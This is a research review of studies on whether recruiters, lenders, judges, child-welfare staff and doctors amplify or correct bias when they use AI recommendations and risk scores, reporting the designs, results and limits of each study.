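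Women's share rose as recruiters looked more closely at candidates. Among candidates from the model's list, the ratio was 0.65 for those whose summaries recruiters viewed, 0.74 for those whose CVs they opened and 0.79 for those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers think the extra scrutiny probably made the results fairer. This is plausible, but the women who reached the later stages may instead have suited the vacancies better. The fairer shortlists attracted no fewer positive replies, so the matches were not obviously worse.

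The average also combines occupations with very different results. In childcare, women had 64% of the CVs, but recruiters contacted them at only 0.73 times the rate for men. In executive management, where men had 75% of the CVs, recruiters contacted women at 1.39 times the rate for men.

Jobindex hides candidates' names, photographs and gender, so it is a poor place to look for openly prejudiced overrides. The same recruiters might have behaved differently if they had seen names and photographs. Individual recruiters accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in gender balance between vacancies. That suggests no small group of recruiters was responsible for the results, although chance heavily affects the gender balance of any one shortlist of about 23 people.

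### When a fair score corrects a prejudice

*Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, 2024) reports another experiment, in which about 500 US technology workers, most with hiring experience, rated applicants for a web developer job. The reviewers could see each applicant's name, CV and interview answers. Some also saw a score from a commercial AI tool, while a comparison group did not. The tool's average scores were about equal for men and women, at 30 and 32 out of 100.

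Reviewers who saw applicants' names but no AI score rated men 2.9 points higher than women. The gap almost vanished when the researchers hid the names from another group, so the applicants' qualifications did not explain it. Reviewers who saw the names and the AI scores rated men only 1.1 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The largest change was among the roughly 40% of reviewers who believed men are better web developers. They rated women 5.6 points lower without the AI score, but only 0.6 points lower with it. If they had been following the advice selectively, they would probably have discounted good scores for women and kept most of the gap.

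This looks like the correction we would expect if reviewers, like some of the loan officers discussed earlier, use group membership because they lack information rather than because they dislike the group.

The evidence for correction is good but not conclusive. The published standard errors imply that chance alone would produce a drop this large in the average gap about one time in five. The change is clearer near the top of the ratings, where it matters most for hiring (6.6 points, p = 0.02). Avery and colleagues did not plan their analysis of reviewers' beliefs in advance.

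Some bias also remained in how reviewers overrode the AI. Only 8% of their ratings were within five points of its scores, and when they departed from a score, they were about six percentage points more likely to go below it for women than for men. The final gender gap was still smaller than without the AI.

### Why the results differ

The four experiments and field studies started from different prejudices and gave reviewers different advice.

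| Study | Reviewers without AI | AI advice | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaudeul and colleagues | Leaned towards women and Germans | Fair, or biased towards men and Germans | Reviewers' preferences passed through, and the generic AI added bias |
| Wilson and colleagues | No clear racial lean | Neutral, or biased for or against White candidates | Reviewers copied the model's bias |
| Kaya and Bogers | Contacted men more often | Recommended men even more often | Recruiters corrected part of the model's bias |
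| Avery and colleagues | Rated women lower | About equal for men and women | The gap shrank, most among reviewers with gendered beliefs |

Differences in the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement over how closely people follow AI. Wilson and colleagues made the candidates equally qualified, so participants had little reason to reject a recommendation. They also had a time limit and were paid the same whatever they chose. The JRC's applicants differed in education, income and other things reviewers cared about, which could outweigh the advice. Those reviewers had also stated their own preferences just before seeing the AI's recommendation, which may have encouraged them to stick to their views.

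The studies don't establish that professionals resist AI and amateurs follow its advice. The professionals in the JRC experiment were judging strangers' performance in arithmetic and money games, where their experience was of little use. Their choices might have been more accurate, and their response to advice quite different, if they had been reviewing real CVs.

None of these designs was very well suited to detecting amplification. Wilson's participants tended to associate White people with high status, but their choices without AI showed no clear racial preference that the AI could strengthen. The JRC's generic AI went against the reviewers' average gender preference. German reviewers advised by an AI that favoured Germans would be a better test, but the JRC's full report contradicts itself about whether the AI moved Germans or Italians more. At Jobindex, recruiters could not see the characteristic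 in question. Avery and colleagues came closest to a good test, with prejudiced reviewers, visible names and advice that people used, and they found that the AI corrected bias instead of amplifying it.

### Evidence from lenders

Lenders may show prejudice mainly in which weak applications they approve. Jung (2025), in *Generous to Men or Harsh to Women?*, gave 720 Egyptian loan officers real past applications with randomly assigned names. The officers approved the same application 6.2% more often when it had a man's name. The gap was concentrated among weak applications, including those for loans that had later defaulted, so the officers were being generous to men more than harsh to women.

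The officers had no AI, but their behaviour suggests where to look for bias if they did. They might approve most of the women a fair model recommended, then approve more of the men than the women it rejected. An auditor who checked only the recommended applicants they turned down would miss this. Lenders can also refuse applicants the model rated as low risk. In a scenario in *Unequal Uncertainty*, a model rates an applicant as a low but uncertain risk, and the lender uses that uncertainty to refuse the loan. Applicants from a disadvantaged group could then do worse than under the model alone.

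*Does Automatic Loan Approval Reduce Gender Bias in SME Lending* (Arraiz, Bruhn and Ruiz-Ortega, 2026) compares automatic approval with loan officers' discretion at a bank in Peru, among small-business owners whose scores were close to a cutoff. Owners above the cutoff automatically received an offer whose size depended on their score, while a loan officer assessed those below it. Just below the cutoff, women were less likely than men to take out a loan, and received smaller amounts. The gap disappeared just above the cutoff.

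Applicants just above and just below a cutoff are usually very similar, so the change is good evidence that the officers' involvement contributed to the gap. Prejudice may not explain the whole gap, since women may also have been more likely to give up during a longer assessment. The change also doesn't show amplification, because the study did not measure how officers treated the same applicants without a scoring system. But where a score already treats men and women alike, sending some cases to a person can bring back a gap that automatic approval avoids.

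Discretion can also help. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the researcher encouraged them to question AI recommendations. The two results are compatible because officers with discretion can correct flawed recommendations but can also make sound ones worse.

### Newer models and the people they leave out

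The AI systems in these studies are old by current standards. The JRC used random forests, which combine many simple decision trees, and Jobindex did not retrain its model during the 27-month study. Wilson and colleagues based their simulated advice on real language models, but participants did not interact with one.

Language models may have different biases from the older tools. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that seven of the ten models tested were biased against men in at least one industry. Other studies have found bias against women, and the direction may depend on the task and the wording of the job advertisement. A recruiter who prefers men might therefore disagree with a language model more often than with the JRC's generic AI. The model's bias will dominate if recruiters follow it as closely as Wilson's participants did, but the recruiters' own bias will dominate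 if they follow it as little as the JRC's professionals did.

Reviewers may also never see some candidates. According to *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), staffing agencies and job boards now routinely use language models to match people with vacancies before any human contact. A recruiter can override a poor recommendation but can't consider someone who never appears on the list. Jobindex's recruiters avoided this problem because they could search the whole database themselves.

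When a model is fairer and more accurate than recruiters, their overrides could make hiring less fair and less accurate. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) had professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool separately score 1,019 interviews for technology jobs. The share of women was over ten percentage points higher on shortlists based on the AI scores than on those based on the recruiters' scores, and the share of people from underrepresented racial minorities was over seven points higher. The AI scores were also generally at least twice as good at predicting applicants' career success a year later. The recruiters never saw the AI scores, so the experiment doesn't show how much of this advantage would remain after human review.

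## Do judges and caseworkers add bias when they depart from risk scores?

Judges and caseworkers add bias in some of the places researchers have studied and reduce it in others. Judges in Virginia gave Black defendants longer sentences than other defendants with the same score, while child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania narrowed a racial gap that the score alone would have produced. There is less evidence on whether having a score makes officials more biased than they were before, and the findings are mixed.

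### How a risk score works

A risk score estimates, from recorded facts, how likely something bad is to happen, such as a defendant missing a court date or a child coming to harm. Many are simpler than the hiring tools in the last section. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts, found that most scores in use rely on older statistical methods rather than machine learning.

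Kentucky's risk score was based on 12 yes-or-no questions, which *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) lists in full. A defendant with a pending case (seven points), a previous missed court date (two), a misdemeanour conviction (two) and a history of drug abuse (two) scored 13, which counted as moderate risk. A felony conviction added one more point, making the defendant high risk.

A pretrial officer told the judge the defendant's risk level, usually by phone, and the judge decided within minutes whether to set money bail, which a defendant has to pay to get out of jail. Until June 2011, judges received no advice on how to use the risk level. A new law then recommended against money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, but judges could depart from the recommendation and set bail anyway.

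As in hiring, comparing officials' decisions only with the score's recommendations can't show whether the score amplified their prejudice. A judge might treat Black defendants worse than the score recommends, but no worse than before the score existed.

### Uneven leniency in Kentucky

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) studied about 142,000 Kentucky bail cases from 2011 to 2013. Before a new law recommended no money bail for defendants with low or moderate risk scores, judges set no money bail for 31% of white defendants and 30% of Black defendants. Among people with low or moderate scores, the recommendation raised that rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 points for Black defendants. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and there was no consistent racial gap among them before or after it.

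Black defendants had somewhat higher risk scores on average, so if judges had followed the recommendations in every case, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail. The actual gap was 9.3 points, which was also larger than the gap before the law introduced the recommendations. This looks like amplification, although judges already had risk levels before the law, so the comparison is with judges who had a score but no recommendation.

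However, most of the gap arose because judges who saw more Black defendants followed the recommendation less often for all defendants, not because individual judges treated Black and white defendants differently. When Albright compared defendants who had the same judge, the racial difference in the recommendation's effect shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant.

An example with two judges shows how this can open a gap.

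| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| White defendants | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Black defendants | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| No money bail, before | 30% | 30% | 30% of each group |
| No money bail, after | 50% | 30% | 42% of white defendants, 34% of Black defendants |

Neither judge treats the two groups differently, but an eight-point gap appears because the judge who becomes more lenient has mostly white defendants.

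Albright's explanation is that a recommendation gives judges cover. Kentucky elects its judges, and if a defendant commits a crime after release, a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with the legislature. One result strongly supports this. For defendants who faced only a misdemeanour charge and had no risk factors, the recommendation gave judges no new information. Judges still became about 15 percentage points more likely to spare these defendants money bail, from a starting rate of 66%. The idea of moral cover requires that advice can change what officials are willing to do without informing them, and it evidently can, though in Kentucky it made judges more lenient.

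Judges with many Black defendants may have felt less protected by the recommendation, but this explanation is more speculative. Their weaker response could have other causes, and the link was no longer statistically significant once Albright accounted for whether a county was rural.

The racial results deserve some caution because they have changed between versions. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a 2019 paper by Albright attributed part of the gap to judges overriding the recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white ones. In the 2024 version, the remaining difference could be due to chance. The 2025 version omits the analysis by race and lowers the estimated effect on defendants near the cutoff from 50% to between 30% and 40%. The recommendation probably widened Kentucky's racial gap, but mainly through uneven use rather than by strengthening individual judges'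 prejudices.

### Harsher sentences at the same score in Virginia

In the early 2000s, Virginia began scoring people convicted of nonviolent felonies and recommending alternatives to jail or prison for those with low scores. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that judges followed this recommendation less than half the time, but that it still influenced them. Defendants just inside the low-risk cutoff were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just outside it.

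In a later *Online Appendix* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023), the same researchers compared the sentences of people with identical scores. The table converts their estimates into percentages. Each row adds a condition to those in the row above, and all four rows account for sex, youth, marital status and employment.

| What the defendants had in common | How much longer Black defendants' sentences were |
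|---|---|
| Risk score | 27% |
| Sentence recommended by the state's guidelines | 15% |
| Judge | 12% |
| Risk according to a second score that uses race | 13% |

This gap remains when Black defendants and others have the same judge, so differences between judges can't explain it, although they could explain the gap in Kentucky. Judges also don't seem to have been correctly allowing for a higher risk among Black defendants that the official score missed, since the second score would have captured at least some of that risk.

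However, the judges appear to have been about as biased after Virginia introduced the score as they were before. Depending on the years they included, Stevenson and Doleac estimated that Black defendants' sentences became between 3% shorter and 6% longer relative to other defendants' sentences, and none of these estimates was distinguishable from no change. The 2019 analysis could not rule out a relative increase of 12%.

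Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation. Black defendants' chance of going to jail or prison would have risen by 3.7 percentage points relative to white defendants', though this result did not hold up in every version of the simulation. Judges may therefore have kept the racial gap smaller than the score would have made it, even though they were harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Black defendants had higher scores as a group, so they benefited when judges ignored the scores, and this may have outweighed the harsher treatment.

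Judges departed from the score most clearly in favour of the young. Defendants under 23 received sentences about 23% shorter than older defendants with the same score, guideline sentence and judge. If judges had always followed the score, young defendants' relative chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points, but it rose by only four. Age is one of the best predictors of reoffending, so it counts heavily in most risk scores, but courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for mercy. Whether the judges were correcting a bias depends on whether youth should count for or against a defendant. The published article, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), concludes that judges departed from the recommendations systematically, which suggests that they had aims other than those the score was designed to serve.

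The one sign of amplification came from the courts where the score seemed to influence judges most. The racial gap in those courts grew after Virginia introduced the score, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more often lenient to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores. The analysis was exploratory and covered only some of the courts, but it fits the lesson of the hiring experiments that advice has little chance to amplify prejudice where people mostly ignore it.

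### Experiments that withheld the score

In Kentucky and Virginia, researchers had to infer what judges would have done without the new policy. In two experiments, researchers instead withheld the score from some participants.

Green and Chen (2019) ran their experiment, reported in *Disparate Interactions*, on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, people who saw the algorithm's advice predicted defendants' behaviour more accurately than those who didn't, though less accurately than the algorithm alone. They also raised fewer false alarms about both Black and white defendants. But for high-risk defendants, the advice affected predictions differently depending on the defendant's race. This is evidence that people can respond differently to the same score. However, the participants were making predictions for a small payment,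 and a judge deciding whether to jail someone may behave differently.

Palo Alto University's *The Role of Risk Assessment Instruments and Algorithms in Criminal Justice* describes an experiment in which Jennifer Skeem and colleagues randomly assigned judges with sentencing experience one of four written cases about a defendant convicted of a drug offence. They wanted to see whether a risk assessment changes how a defendant's social class affects the sentence. Stevenson and Doleac report that the risk assessment increased the disparity between poorer and richer defendants, possibly by triggering negative stereotypes about poor people.

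This experiment is the most direct evidence of amplification in the courts, because it randomly assigned judges to see a risk score or no score. Its main weakness is that the defendant was imaginary, whereas a judge who sentences a real person has to face that person and perhaps an appeal.

Virginia's judges gave unemployed defendants sentences about 7% shorter than those of employed defendants with the same score, guideline sentence and judge. This can be consistent with what Skeem and colleagues found, because the Virginia figure compares judges with the score, while Skeem and colleagues compared them with other judges. If unemployment raises a defendant's score, a judge can be more lenient than the score recommends and still be harsher than a judge who never saw the score.

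### Child-welfare staff who corrected the score

The best evidence that people correct risk scores comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff on a child-abuse hotline decide which calls to investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20 for most calls, based on the family's records with public services. If the score shows a very high risk that the child will end up in care, staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

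For more than a year, a technical fault fed some wrong inputs into the score, mostly zeros for families that did have a history. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* uses this fault to test whether staff noticed the errors. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, but only about 30% of the rest. They seem to have chosen well: more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others. Staff also resisted scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all calls that needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss, but only 57% of those that the fault had put in that group.

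The staff clearly did better than the score alone would have. They had two advantages that many reviewers lack. They could get the correct information themselves, because they had heard the call and could look up the family's records, and they had learned the job before the score existed. Staff who start later may be less able to spot its mistakes.

Staff can catch faulty scores without correcting prejudice, but the racial gap in investigations did not grow after the county introduced the score. The share of calls that staff investigated fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. Among the highest-risk calls, it rose for both groups, and slightly more for white children. The researchers also found no sign that staff treated these calls differently in poorer neighbourhoods.

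Cheng and colleagues (2022) compared Allegheny's decisions with those the score alone would have produced. This appears to be the source of the earlier figures, in which staff narrowed a racial gap from 20% to 9%. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute writes that staff did this by "making holistic risk assessments and adjusting for the algorithm's limitations." The two studies are consistent, since following the score alone would have meant investigating Black children much more often than white children, and staff used their discretion to keep the gap close to what it had been.

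It is harder to tell whether the smaller gap was fairer, because these figures cover all the Black and white children whom people called about, not children in equal danger. If the score exaggerated the risk to Black children, for example because poorer families leave more records with public services, then staff corrected a bias. If the score was accurate, staff may have left some Black children without help.

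### Outcomes that nobody sees

To evaluate an override, we need to know what would have happened without it. The mistake is obvious when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but McKay points out that it is impossible to observe when a judge detains someone who would have come back to court and broken no law.

Suppose a score recommends releasing 100 defendants, and a judge detains 20 of them. Of the 80 who go free, 12 miss court or commit a crime, a failure rate of 15%. If three of the 20 detained defendants would also have failed, the judge chose no better than chance. If ten would have, the judge recognised a risk that the score had missed. The court's records are the same in both cases, because they can't show what the detained defendants would have done if released.

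We can't find out whether the judge knew anything useful beyond the score by assuming that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same score. That already assumes the judge knew nothing more.

A better method is to compare judges in courts that assign cases at random, because each judge then sees similar defendants. Suppose one judge releases 80 out of 100 defendants, and 12 of them fail. A more lenient judge releases 95 out of 100, including everyone the first judge would have released, and 18 of them fail. The 15 extra releases account for six extra failures, a rate of 40%, so the stricter judge was detaining unusually risky people. This method can't measure the risk of defendants whom even the most lenient judge detains, so researchers have to make assumptions about them.

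Child welfare has the same problem. In Allegheny County, the evidence that staff chose well comes only from the calls they investigated. When staff dismissed a call despite a high score, no caseworker visited the home to find out whether the dismissal was right.

Even recorded outcomes can mislead, because rearrests depend on how many police officers an area has as well as on how many crimes people commit there. A score that predicts rearrest accurately may therefore exaggerate how dangerous people from heavily policed neighbourhoods are, and a judge who discounts it would appear to be making errors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi have more confidence in studies of missed court dates, which depend less on policing.

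### Facts that the data leave out

An official may also depart from a risk score for good reasons that no dataset records. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mention a defendant's remorse or a gang tattoo. Sentencing judges can also consider how much punishment a crime deserves, which has little to do with the risk of reoffending.

In Virginia, Black defendants' sentences were 27% longer than those of others with the same risk score, but only 15% longer once the researchers also accounted for the guideline sentence. Anyone who had only the scores would have greatly overestimated the judges' bias. Accounting for facts that are still missing could shrink the remaining gap or widen it.

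Officials don't always deserve the benefit of the doubt when the data are incomplete. Judges notice irrelevant things in person, such as a defendant's manner, and their impressions may be prejudiced. A judge who sees remorse more readily in white defendants would have a sincere reason for every override and still produce a racial gap.

### How much judges differ

A randomised trial avoids many of these difficulties because it compares judges' decisions with and without a score in similar cases. Imai and colleagues (2023) and Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) report the first such trial in real courts, which covered 1,891 cases and used a common pretrial score called the Public Safety Assessment. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges followed its recommendations 70% of the time, but that having the score did not significantly change how often they were too harsh or too lenient, for either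 sex or any racial group.

The trial is good evidence against a large effect on judges' accuracy, but weaker evidence about the racial gap. Even if half the defendants had been Black, a rough calculation puts the margin of error for any change in that gap at about eight percentage points, as large as the shift in Kentucky. A 2024 review by Lawson and colleagues of 21 articles also found little evidence that risk scores affect racial gaps, but few of the studies were strong.

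Ben-Michael and colleagues also compared the judges with the score alone. They found that the score would have made more mistakes and imposed cash bail unnecessarily often, so making judges follow it would have led to worse decisions in that court. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) found nearly the opposite with a machine-learning model they built themselves. In their simulation, replacing the judges' release decisions with the model's could have cut crime by up to 24.7% while also reducing racial disparities. Overrides do more harm when the score is good, so neither result shows how much discretion judges should have elsewhere.

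Judges also differ a great deal. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang used random assignment to compare each bail judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, but the study covered only 62 judges, so this group was probably about six people.

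To find out what the better judges were doing, the researchers collected details from the case files that the algorithm had not used. The better judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The worse judges were more likely to detain people with an out-of-state address, although such an address was a poor predictor of misconduct.

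These results are about accuracy rather than bias, but a bad rule of thumb could also create bias. A judge who wrongly treats an out-of-state address as a warning sign will detain too many people from any group more likely to have one, even if the judge feels no hostility towards that group.

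## What do clinical studies show about doctors who take advice from AI?

Doctors, especially inexperienced ones, often follow wrong advice from an AI system. A biased system can also lead doctors to treat groups differently when they otherwise would not. There is much less evidence that AI advice amplifies a prejudice doctors already have. In one large experiment, a fair system widened a racial gap in the accuracy of general doctors' diagnoses, but a lack of knowledge probably explains this better than prejudice does.

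### Do doctors follow wrong advice?

Radiologists use a standard scale, BI-RADS, to grade how suspicious a mammogram looks. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had simulated the AI. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

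| Radiologists | Correct grades with right advice | Correct grades with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The inexperienced radiologists had read mammograms for an average of five months, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. But even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the grades wrong when the AI's advice was wrong.

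These figures compare how radiologists did with wrong and right advice, but not how they did without advice. Correct suggestions may have helped them reach 80%, so they might have scored lower on their own. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) adds that systems in clinical use make far fewer errors than 12 in 40, and that the radiologists' grades had no consequences for patients. The experiment is good evidence that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but it can't show how often this happens in hospitals.

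In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated only 23% of the scans as unremarkable, compared with 63% when they worked alone. The figure for moderately experienced readers fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. Each percentage comes from only 30 ratings, but the results are consistent with the mammography study's finding that experience offers some protection.

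AI can also mislead doctors by failing to flag something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. Of the cancers the AI missed, the typical reader found 71% when working alone but only 39% with the AI.

Doctors in other experiments were much harder to mislead. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024), doctors diagnosed a photograph before they saw the AI's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, they replaced a correct leading diagnosis with it in fewer than 2% of cases. The rate was low partly because few of their first diagnoses were correct, and probably also because they had committed to an answer first.

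In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians to see the AI's suggestion either before or after making their own diagnosis. When the suggestion was wrong, both groups did worse if they saw it first.

Xu and colleagues also varied how the AI justified its suggestions. Wrong suggestions lowered the public's accuracy by about 15 percentage points without an explanation, and by 21 points when a language model explained them. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that the public found these explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

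The physicians resisted wrong suggestions that came with the same kind of explanation. But their task was harder, and only 11.5% of their leading diagnoses were correct without AI. Bad advice couldn't lower their accuracy much further, so this is weaker evidence of resistance than it seems.

Training may not be enough to protect doctors from bad AI advice. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, could consult a language model about six cases. Those whose model gave deliberately wrong advice in three of the cases reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the harm.

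Doctors also sometimes make too little use of good advice. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians scored 76% on difficult cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Following a good system can help patients. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists.

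### Do doctors absorb a model's bias?

A biased model can mislead doctors about the same kind of patient again and again.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested standard and deliberately biased AI models on 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in US hospitals. The clinicians judged why patients were struggling to breathe, and 73% of their judgements were correct without AI. A standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while the biased models lowered it by 11.3 points. One of the biased models rated pneumonia as highly likely in anyone aged 80 or over.

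Some clinicians also saw a heat map of the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model. This could have exposed the bias, because the map sometimes highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, slightly less than without the map, but the difference could be due to chance.

In University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, gives an example of how this could strengthen an existing prejudice. If doctors have often missed heart failure in women, a model trained on their diagnoses could learn that women are at lower risk, and doctors who relied on it would miss even more cases. The experiment shows that doctors can adopt a model's mistakes, but it doesn't show the whole process because it measured overall accuracy rather than a gap between male and female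 patients.

Doctors may be unable to notice a model's bias because they see one patient at a time. Sánchez discusses an audit of a commercial algorithm that selected patients for extra care and used past spending as a measure of illness. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. In a simulation, measuring illness directly raised the proportion of Black patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

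### Advice as an instruction or a description

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) measured gaps between groups directly. The researchers recruited 438 clinicians from hospitals in the United States and Canada and 516 non-experts, mostly through social media and university email lists. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. Participants were told to call the police only if they thought the man might become violent.

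Adam and colleagues randomly varied whether the same summary described the man as white or Black, and whether it said he was Muslim or did not mention religion.

Some participants had no AI advice, while others received advice from either an unbiased model or one that recommended calling the police more often for Black and Muslim men. The researchers created the biased model by training GPT-2, an early language model, on just 2,000 short example sentences. They worded the advice either as an instruction, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help", or as a description that flagged the call for a risk of violence and left the decision to the participant.

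The table shows odds ratios for calling the police. A ratio of 1 means equal treatment, and a ratio above 1 means participants were more likely to call the police on the Black or Muslim man.

| Advice | Clinicians, Black men | Clinicians, Muslim men | Non-experts, Black men | Non-experts, Muslim men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| Biased instruction | 1.54 | 1.49 | 1.55 | 1.72 |
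| Biased description | 1.12 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.83 |

If clinicians called the police on 30% of white men, for example, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean that they called the police on about 40% of Black men in the same situation. Only the ratios for biased instructions differed from 1 by more than chance could easily explain.

Neither group showed a clear bias without AI, so the bias came from the model, as it did in the résumé-screening experiment by Wilson and colleagues. Medical experience did not clearly protect participants from it. Adam and colleagues caution that they stated race and religion explicitly in the text, which may have put participants on their guard. A name, a voice or a photograph might have revealed prejudices that the summaries did not.

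The descriptions worked mainly because participants complied with them less. An instruction from the biased model to call the police nearly tripled the odds that clinicians would do so, while a flag from the same model had no clear effect. Flags from the unbiased model did raise clinicians' odds of calling the police, by 57%. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model flagged so many calls that clinicians found it unreasonable. Non-experts did not clearly respond to flags from either model, so they ignored good advice as well as bad.

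There is strong evidence that the wording changed how far clinicians complied, but weaker evidence that it changed the racial gap. Based on the published margins of error, chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between 1.54 and 1.12 about one time in four. Chance would produce a difference as large as the equivalent one for Muslim men, between 1.49 and 0.79, much less often.

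Other details of presentation can matter. Groh and colleagues gave doctors three buttons: one made the AI's suggestion their leading diagnosis, one added it to their list, and one left the list unchanged. Moving the first button from the top to the bottom made doctors nine percentage points less likely to choose it. It also made their leading diagnoses less accurate, by 12 points for dermatologists and seven for primary care physicians, because it discouraged them from adopting suggestions that were often right.

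### Errors that remain after the AI is gone

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) tested whether people keep making a model's mistakes once they no longer see its advice. The participants were 169 psychology students in the first experiment and about 200 online volunteers in each of the other two, not clinicians.

Participants diagnosed a fictional disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in images of tissue samples. The simulated AI was right about most samples but always wrong about one type, in which the colours were split 40 to 60. People could usually classify these correctly without help. In the first experiment, those with the AI got 2.2 out of ten wrong on average, compared with 0.7 for those without it.

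In the second experiment, the AI stopped giving advice partway through. Participants who had used it misclassified 35% of the 40/60 samples while they had the advice and 18% afterwards. People who never had the AI had an error rate of about 5%. In the third experiment, the error rate fell only from 37% with the AI to 33% after it was gone.

Participants might have learned a false rule from the AI, or they might have needed time to start looking carefully again. Their answers about a new kind of sample that was split exactly 50 to 50 favour the first explanation, because careless people would have divided their answers about evenly. In the third experiment, people who had already used the AI classified an average of 3.7 of these five samples in the direction of its earlier mistakes. Those who had not yet used it classified 2.7 that way, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing.

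Working alone first did not protect people from the AI's wrong advice either. Participants who began without the AI misclassified 7% of the 40/60 samples, but this rose to 37% once they received its advice. This seems to conflict with Xu and colleagues' finding that people resist wrong advice better if they diagnose first. However, Xu's participants committed to an answer about the same image before seeing the advice, while Vicente and Matute's had only practised on other samples. In the third experiment, 81% of participants noticed that the AI made mistakes, but noticing was not enough to protect them.

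These results are good evidence that a simple error can outlast the advice that caused it, but they may not apply to doctors, who have spent years learning to diagnose real diseases. The errors were also about coloured cells rather than groups of people. If doctors can learn a bias against women from a model in the same way, their decisions would not immediately become fair again when the model was switched off. Amplification would also be harder to measure, because a hospital that tested its doctors' unaided judgement after years of AI use might mistake bias they had learned from the model for bias they already had.

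The closest evidence from real clinics is about doctors losing skill rather than inheriting bias. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who performed colonoscopies without AI before and after their clinics introduced it for routine use. They found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these unaided colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4% after. The study compared two three-month periods, so a change in the patients could also explain the drop.

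### How a fair model widened a gap between skin tones

Groh and colleagues come closest to showing amplification in medicine. They gave 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care physicians from 39 countries photographs of 46 skin diseases, spread almost evenly across skin tones, and let them suggest up to three diagnoses. Without AI, dermatologists included the right disease 38% of the time and primary care physicians 19% of the time. Overall, doctors were four percentage points less accurate for dark skin than for light skin.

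The doctors then saw a suggestion from a model that was about equally accurate for all skin tones. On the eight main diseases, the more basic of two versions of the model raised the accuracy of dermatologists' leading diagnoses from 27% to 36%, and that of primary care physicians from 13% to 22%. But it widened the gap in accuracy between light and dark skin by about five points among primary care physicians, while the gap did not clearly change among dermatologists.

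This fits the pattern of amplification unusually well, because the doctors already had a gap, the model was fair, and the gap grew when the doctors used the model. But the doctors' original gap may not have been a prejudice. Skin diseases can look quite different on dark skin. The rash of Lyme disease, for example, is typically red or pink on light skin but can look brown, black or purple on darker skin. Primary care physicians who saw mostly or only white patients were seven points less accurate for dark skin, which suggests that many of them lacked practice.

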